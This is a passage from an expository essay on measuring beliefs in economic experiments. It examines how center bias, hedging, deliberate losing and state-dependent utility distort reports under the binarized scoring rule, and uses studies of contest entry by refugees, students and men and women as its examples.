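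Careless or confused answers could explain the refugees' apparent pessimism if such answers were more common in that group. Suppose beliefs were accurate on average, but some people picked one of the eleven answers at random, which gives an average of 50%. To bring the refugees' average down from 72% to 60%, about 54% of them would have had to do this, compared with 14% of the southerners and 25% of the Korean-Chinese participants. Those shares look implausibly high, but a later task gives some reason to take them seriously. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of ten rows, and 43% of the refugees switched back and forth, compared with 10% of the southerners and 24% of the Korean-Chinese participants. No consistent attitude to risk would explain such switching. The similarity between the two sets of shares may be a coincidence, but I would not call the refugees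 pessimistic on this evidence alone.

When Choi and colleagues control for scores on the reasoning test, the gap in reported chances between refugees and southerners with similar contest scores falls from 11 points to less than 1. They conclude that people with lower reasoning scores held more pessimistic beliefs. But these people may also have had more trouble understanding the slide that explained their pay as (1 − *x*)², so their reports may not match their beliefs.

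#### Flattened reports

Choi and colleagues also compare each person's report with a chance calculated from everyone's scores. They convert both to odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The logarithm of the reported odds rose by only about 0.57 for each rise of 1 in the logarithm of the calculated odds. It would have risen by 1 if reports matched the calculated chances. At that rate of 0.57, a player who reports 50% when the chance is 50% would report about 78% when the chance is 90%.

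In their model, this is probability weighting, a tendency to treat high and low chances as less different than they are, but center bias flattens reports in the same way. The player who applies a square root to each chance of the prize, and so reports a belief of 90% as 83%, would produce a figure of about 0.7 even with accurate beliefs. Players who knew little about their opponents would also have had good reason not to hold extreme beliefs.

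#### What the bonus can repair

Choi and colleagues also use the reports to model who enters the contest. They multiply the utility of the contest pay by the reported chance of winning, then subtract the utility of the ordinary pay. Relating entry directly to this difference gives a coefficient of 0.30. The coefficient rises to 3.2 when they use the random bonus as an instrument, which filters out random measurement errors. They say this tenfold increase is consistent with measurement error.

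Beliefs may not be the main source of that error, because the model also infers each person's utility function from the lottery task. For a participant with 15 points and a reported chance of 80%, the difference in utility is 495 units if their lottery choices suggest a strong taste for gambling, and about half a unit if the choices suggest mild caution. A few slips in the lottery task can therefore change the result more than any misreported probability could. The bonus is also a fairly weak instrument. Its first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of strength, is 7.5, and economists commonly want at least 10. Using the calculated chance of winning as the instrument instead gives an F-statistic of 25 and a similar coefficient of 3.5.

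Using bonus points as an instrument for beliefs doesn't correct for people systematically shading their reports toward 50%. Each bonus point raised entry by about 3.2 percentage points and reports by about 2.55, a ratio of 1.26. If people shaded their reports a quarter of the way to 50%, their beliefs rose by 3.4 points, and the ratio of the increase in entry to the increase in beliefs should be 0.94. A researcher who took the reports at face value would then overstate how strongly beliefs affect entry. The ratio is only an illustration, since a bonus point also raises pay under both schemes.

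Participants chose their pay scheme before the third round but reported their chance of winning after it, when they knew their score. Even honest reports may therefore differ from the beliefs that guided the choice.

### The contest with and without payment details

Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's contest to find out whether details of the payment rule also distort people's reports about themselves. They recruited 147 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and analyzed data from the 142 who identified as male or female. Students took part over a video call. They had two minutes per round to add pairs of two-digit numbers, and they chose between the same two pay schemes as in the original contest.

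At the end, students divided 100 percentage points among the four possible ranks to show how likely they thought each was. They could win $4 under a version of the binarized rule for four outcomes, in which the chance of the prize is

½(1 + 2*p*ₐ − *w*),

where *p*ₐ is the probability placed on the student's actual rank and *w* is the sum of the squares of all four probabilities. With two outcomes, this is the ordinary binarized rule. A student who puts 25% on each rank has a 62.5% chance of the prize whatever happens, so 25% is the safe answer here, as 50% is when there are two outcomes.

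All the students read that accurate answers gave them the best chance of winning the $4. Sixty-eight of them also saw the formula, worked examples and their own four chances of winning the prize, while the other 74 did not. The table compares women with men who performed equally well.

| Women compared with men | Without payment details | With payment details |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of ranking first | 15 points lower | 4 points lower |
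| Share entering the contest | 26 points lower | 36 points lower |
| Share entering, at equal reported confidence | 15 points lower | 38 points lower |

Without the details, the results agree with Niederle and Vesterlund's. Men were more confident, and their confidence accounted for part of the gap in entry. With the details, a researcher would conclude that men and women were about equally confident and that something else, such as a taste for competition, explained the whole gap. Danz and colleagues attribute the change to center bias, which moved the men's reports more because they started further from an even split.

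The contrast between the groups is weaker than it looks. The 15-point gap is statistically significant and the 4-point gap is not, but the gaps differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The entry gap in the second row also shows how much samples of this size vary. It widened from 26 points to 36, and the payment details cannot be the cause because students made that choice before anyone asked about their beliefs.

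The size of the effect is also hard to explain by center bias alone. In their appendix, Danz and colleagues model center bias as a fixed probability that a person reports the center instead of their belief. A gap in confidence then shrinks by that proportion. They estimate this probability at 22% in the urn experiment, which would reduce a 15-point gap to about 12 points, not 4. They also fit a version in which the pull toward the center grows as beliefs become more extreme, and report that simulations with the model forecast most of the distortions. But they could not use the model to recover the gap in confidence from reports in which center bias had hidden it.

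The results without payment details have better support. Danz and colleagues cite a study by María Recalde and Lise Vesterlund that put Niederle and Vesterlund's original question about rank to 263 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Women were 25 percentage points less likely than men to say they had come first, and controlling for these answers reduced the gender gap in tournament entry from 28 points to 19.

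### When the player already has money on the result

Contests also differ from urns because a player who entered the contest earns much more after a win than after a loss, while nobody minds which urn the computer picks. The binarized rule offers the same 2,000 won prize after a win or a loss, but the money may be worth more to the player after one than after the other.

Write *D*₁ for the extra utility that the prize brings after a win, and *D*₀ for the extra utility after a loss. The part of the player's expected utility that depends on the report *x* is

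*p* *D*₁[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*) *D*₀[1 − *x*²].

Raising the report slightly adds 2*p* *D*₁(1 − *x*) and takes away 2(1 − *p*) *D*₀*x*. The two are equal when

*x* = *p* *D*₁ / [*p* *D*₁ + (1 − *p*) *D*₀].

If *D*₁ and *D*₀ are equal, the best report is *p*. Otherwise, the best report is the player's believed odds multiplied by *D*₁/*D*₀. *Identification of misreported beliefs* derives the same condition for every proper binarized rule, so a different formula for the error would not remove the distortion.

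Here is an example with a player whose utility is the square root of their money. The player has 10,000 won in hand, has 14 points in the contest and so stands to gain 28,000 won, and believes their chance of having won is 70%. After a win, the prize raises their money from 38,000 to 40,000 won, which adds 200 − 194.94 = 5.06 units of utility. After a loss, it raises their money from 10,000 to 12,000 won, which adds 109.54 − 100 = 9.54 units. The best report is

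(0.7 × 5.06) / (0.7 × 5.06 + 0.3 × 9.54) = 0.55.

The player reports 55% instead of 70%, because the prize works as insurance against losing the contest. If answers are limited to multiples of 10, the player reports 60%. The player also underreports other beliefs, reporting 90% as 83%, 50% as 35% and 30% as 19%.

If someone believes their chance of winning is 30%, center bias raises the chance they report, while this kind of hedging lowers it. The lower report looks like modesty. Because hedging increases with risk aversion, it also brings back the confusion between confidence and risk attitudes that paying in chances of a prize was supposed to prevent. Only people who entered the contest have a stake to hedge, so hedging also lowers entrants' apparent confidence relative to that of people who stayed out.

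The size of the distortion depends on which money people take into account. If the same player counts a million won of savings along with the money in hand, the two extra utilities are almost equal and the best report is 69.7%. But a person who counts their savings this way would hardly be risk-averse over such small sums under any payment rule.

### Paying for the contest or the report

The experimenter can remove the stake by flipping a coin at the end and paying for only the contest or only the report. If the coin selects the contest, the report has no effect. If it selects the report, the contest pays nothing, so the player has 10,000 won whether they win or lose the contest. The prize then adds 9.54 units of utility in both cases, and the best report is 70%. The same argument works for any utility function over money, but it assumes that the player evaluates each possible payment separately.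 The coin also halves the incentive, so a 10-point misreport that cost 20 won on average now costs 10.

Choi and colleagues drew one of the three counting rounds at random and paid for that round, plus a participation fee of 50,000 won. Participants could also win the 2,000-won prize for the belief whichever round was drawn, so a contest entrant could still be paid for both the contest and the belief.

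The resulting distortion was probably small for people who counted the fee as money in hand. Suppose the square-root player with a belief of 70% solved 12 tables in each of the first two rounds, had 14 points in the third, and expected to win both contest rounds or neither. Before the draw, their best report is 67%, which the grid rounds to 70%. The instructions mention the draw just before the belief question, so some players may already have known which round counted. For a player who knew it was the third, the best report is 65%, still just on the 70% side of the switch point. But a player who ignored the fee and counted each round's earnings from zero would do best to report about 33%. We can't tell from the payment records which way people thought about it.

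The average reports were too low in all three groups, as hedging predicts. But hedging probably does not explain the differences between groups. The refugees underestimated their chances the most, even though they entered the contest least often and so fewer of them had third-round winnings to insure.

According to *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026), a 2010 study by Mariana Blanco and colleagues found that people paid for both a choice in a game and a stated belief hedged in some problems. They could hedge by changing the choice as well as the belief, so a researcher who looked only at the stated beliefs could miss part of the effect.

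### Losing on purpose

Random payment does not stop players from affecting the event they are asked about. A player who loses on purpose can report a 0% chance of winning and be certain it is right.

Pęski and Stewart use Niederle and Vesterlund's $1 bonus for correctly guessing one's rank as an example. A participant who expected to do badly could solve nothing, guess "fourth" and be almost sure of the dollar. Giving up a 1% chance of winning $20 in the contest would cost them 20 cents on average, but certainty about their rank would be worth 50 cents if trying would have left them only 50% sure of it.

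Under the binarized rule, an honest player with belief *p* has a chance of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) of the prize. Losing the contest on purpose raises that chance by *p*(1 − *p*) but gives up a chance *p* of the contest winnings. For a risk-neutral player, this pays only if the prize multiplied by (1 − *p*) is larger than the winnings. With a prize of 2,000 won and winnings of 28,000, it never does. The winnings were still worth about 9,300 won after allowing for the one-in-three chance that the third round counted. The Korean participants also learned about the belief question only after they had finished counting. Pęski and Stewart doubt that such secrecy works in experiments that ask for beliefs repeatedly, and they regard it as misleading if the design depends on people believing that they can treat each task in isolation.

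Their main result identifies which questions an experimenter can pay people to answer without changing how they should act in the task itself. On a test that pays for each correct answer, no payment can strictly reward honest reports of the chance of scoring above a cutoff and also preserve the test's incentives for every possible belief. This is because, when someone finds two answers to a test question equally good, even a tiny bonus for a more predictable score will decide between them. An experimenter can instead ask how much the person expects to earn, or how much they expect their score to improve between two parts of the test.

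The crossover mechanism, which pays either by the event or by a lottery, gives an honest player a (1 + *p*²)/2 chance of the prize, where *p* is the player's chance of winning the contest. This always rises with *p*. Under the binarized rule, the chance of the prize falls as *p* rises from 0 to 50%, so a player who expects to lose gains a little by losing on purpose. Pęski and Stewart build their own payments as variants of the crossover mechanism for this reason.

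### Why no bet can settle the question

An experimenter can remove the money at stake in the contest, but not the players' pride in winning. Some players may get more enjoyment from 2,000 won after winning the contest, while others may get more from it after losing, because it cheers them up. In either case, *D*₁ and *D*₀ differ, even if the experimenter pays for only one task.

Economists call such preferences state-dependent, because the value of money depends on which state of the world occurs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts the standard example, in which a woman believes her paralyzed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth three times as much, the binarized rule leads her to report 25%.

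Her report can't reveal this, because the formula depends only on the products *p* *D*₁ and (1 − *p*) *D*₀, which many different beliefs can produce. A report of 70% fits a belief of 70% in someone who values the prize equally in both states. It also fits a belief of 50% if the prize is worth 2.3 times as much after a win, and a belief of 90% if it is worth about a quarter as much. More bets would not help, because these three people would all make the same choice in any bet that pays money depending on the result. *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996), by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, is about this problem. In *Probabilities and Beliefs* (1996), Karni argues that the usual definition of subjective probability depends on a tacit convention that money is worth the same in every state. Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious"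 but that he would live with it until something better came along.

If the aim is to predict which bets people will take, a reported chance that mixes belief and taste works as well as the belief itself. This may be part of the reason why, in Burdea and Woon's review, beliefs elicited with proper scoring rules predicted people's actions better without being closer to the truth. But such a report doesn't help a researcher who wants to know why people enter contests. A player who loves winning may value the prize more after a win and so overstate their chance. The researcher would then record a taste for competition as confidence, and would underestimate that taste when comparing people with equal reported confidence.

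#### Detecting a misreport

*Identification of misreported beliefs* proposes one extra question that reveals the direction of a misreport. The experimenter needs a way to make a win more likely, such as adding a point to the player's score. The player chooses between two coin tosses. The first gives both the prize and the extra point on heads, and neither on tails. The second gives the prize on heads and the point on tails.

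The two tosses offer the same chance of the prize and the same chance of the point. They differ only in whether the prize arrives when a win is more likely. If the point raises the player's belief from *p* to *q*, the first toss is better by

½(*q* − *p*)(*D*₁ − *D*₀).

A player who prefers the first toss therefore values the prize more after a win and has overstated their chance. A player who prefers the second has understated it, and an indifferent player has reported it honestly. The experimenter needs to know only that the point raises the belief, not by how much.

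The extra point must count only towards winning, since a point that also raised pay would affect the player directly. The incentive is also weak. For the square-root player with 28,000 won at stake, a point that raises the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points makes the second toss better by about 10 to 20 won. A player who doesn't care about such a small sum may answer the extra question as carelessly as the original one.

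#### Recovering the belief

Tsakas later found a way to recover the belief itself by asking about something the person has no stake in. In the contest, for example, the computer might secretly add ranking points to the player's score with a 50% chance. The experimenter would then ask the player how likely it is that the computer added nothing if the player won, and how likely if the player lost. Once the result is fixed, the player shouldn't care whether the computer added points, so the usual payment rules can be used safely.

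Suppose the player believes that their chance of winning is 70% without the extra points and 90% with them. Their overall chance is 80%, so they should answer 0.35/0.80 = 43.75% for a win and 0.15/0.20 = 75% for a loss. The experimenter works backwards from these answers. The overall chance of winning, *W*, has to satisfy

0.4375*W* + 0.75(1 − *W*) = 0.5,

which gives *W* = 0.8. The chance of winning without extra points is then 0.4375 × 0.8/0.5 = 70%.

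Small errors in the answers become large errors in the result. If the player can report only multiples of 10, the same calculation gives 60% for answers of 40% and 80%, but 53% for answers of 40% and 70%. The method also requires people to reason backwards from results to causes, and participants in the urn experiment by Danz and colleagues rarely did this exactly. Tsakas suggests correcting for such mistakes with extra data on how people update their beliefs. Pride may also interfere, because a player who wants to have won without help cares whether the computer added points. An alternative is to use evidence of doubtful reliability, such as a forecast of the result that has a 50% chance of being pure noise.

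Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, describe two methods that are even more demanding. One assumes that utility has upper and lower limits, and according to Tsakas its estimate approaches the true belief only as the payments become extremely large. The other first infers the person's existing stake from their choices, which works better when the stake is money at risk in a contest than when it is pride.

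### Wanting to bet on oneself

Psychologists call the liking for bets on one's own ability a preference for control. Benoît and colleagues estimate that, under the matching method, it would lead someone who believed their chance of winning was 60% to report about 71%. In their appendix, they cite earlier psychological studies with some evidence that more confident people lean more towards betting on themselves. A preference that grows with confidence would exaggerate differences in confidence, whereas center bias hides them.

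It is doubtful that this estimate carries over to the binarized rule, because the two methods give players different ways to bet on themselves. Players bet more on themselves under the matching method whenever they raise their report. Under the binarized rule, the prize is likelier after a win than after a loss only if the report is above 50%, so a timid player who believes their chance of winning is 45% has a reason to report more than 50%.
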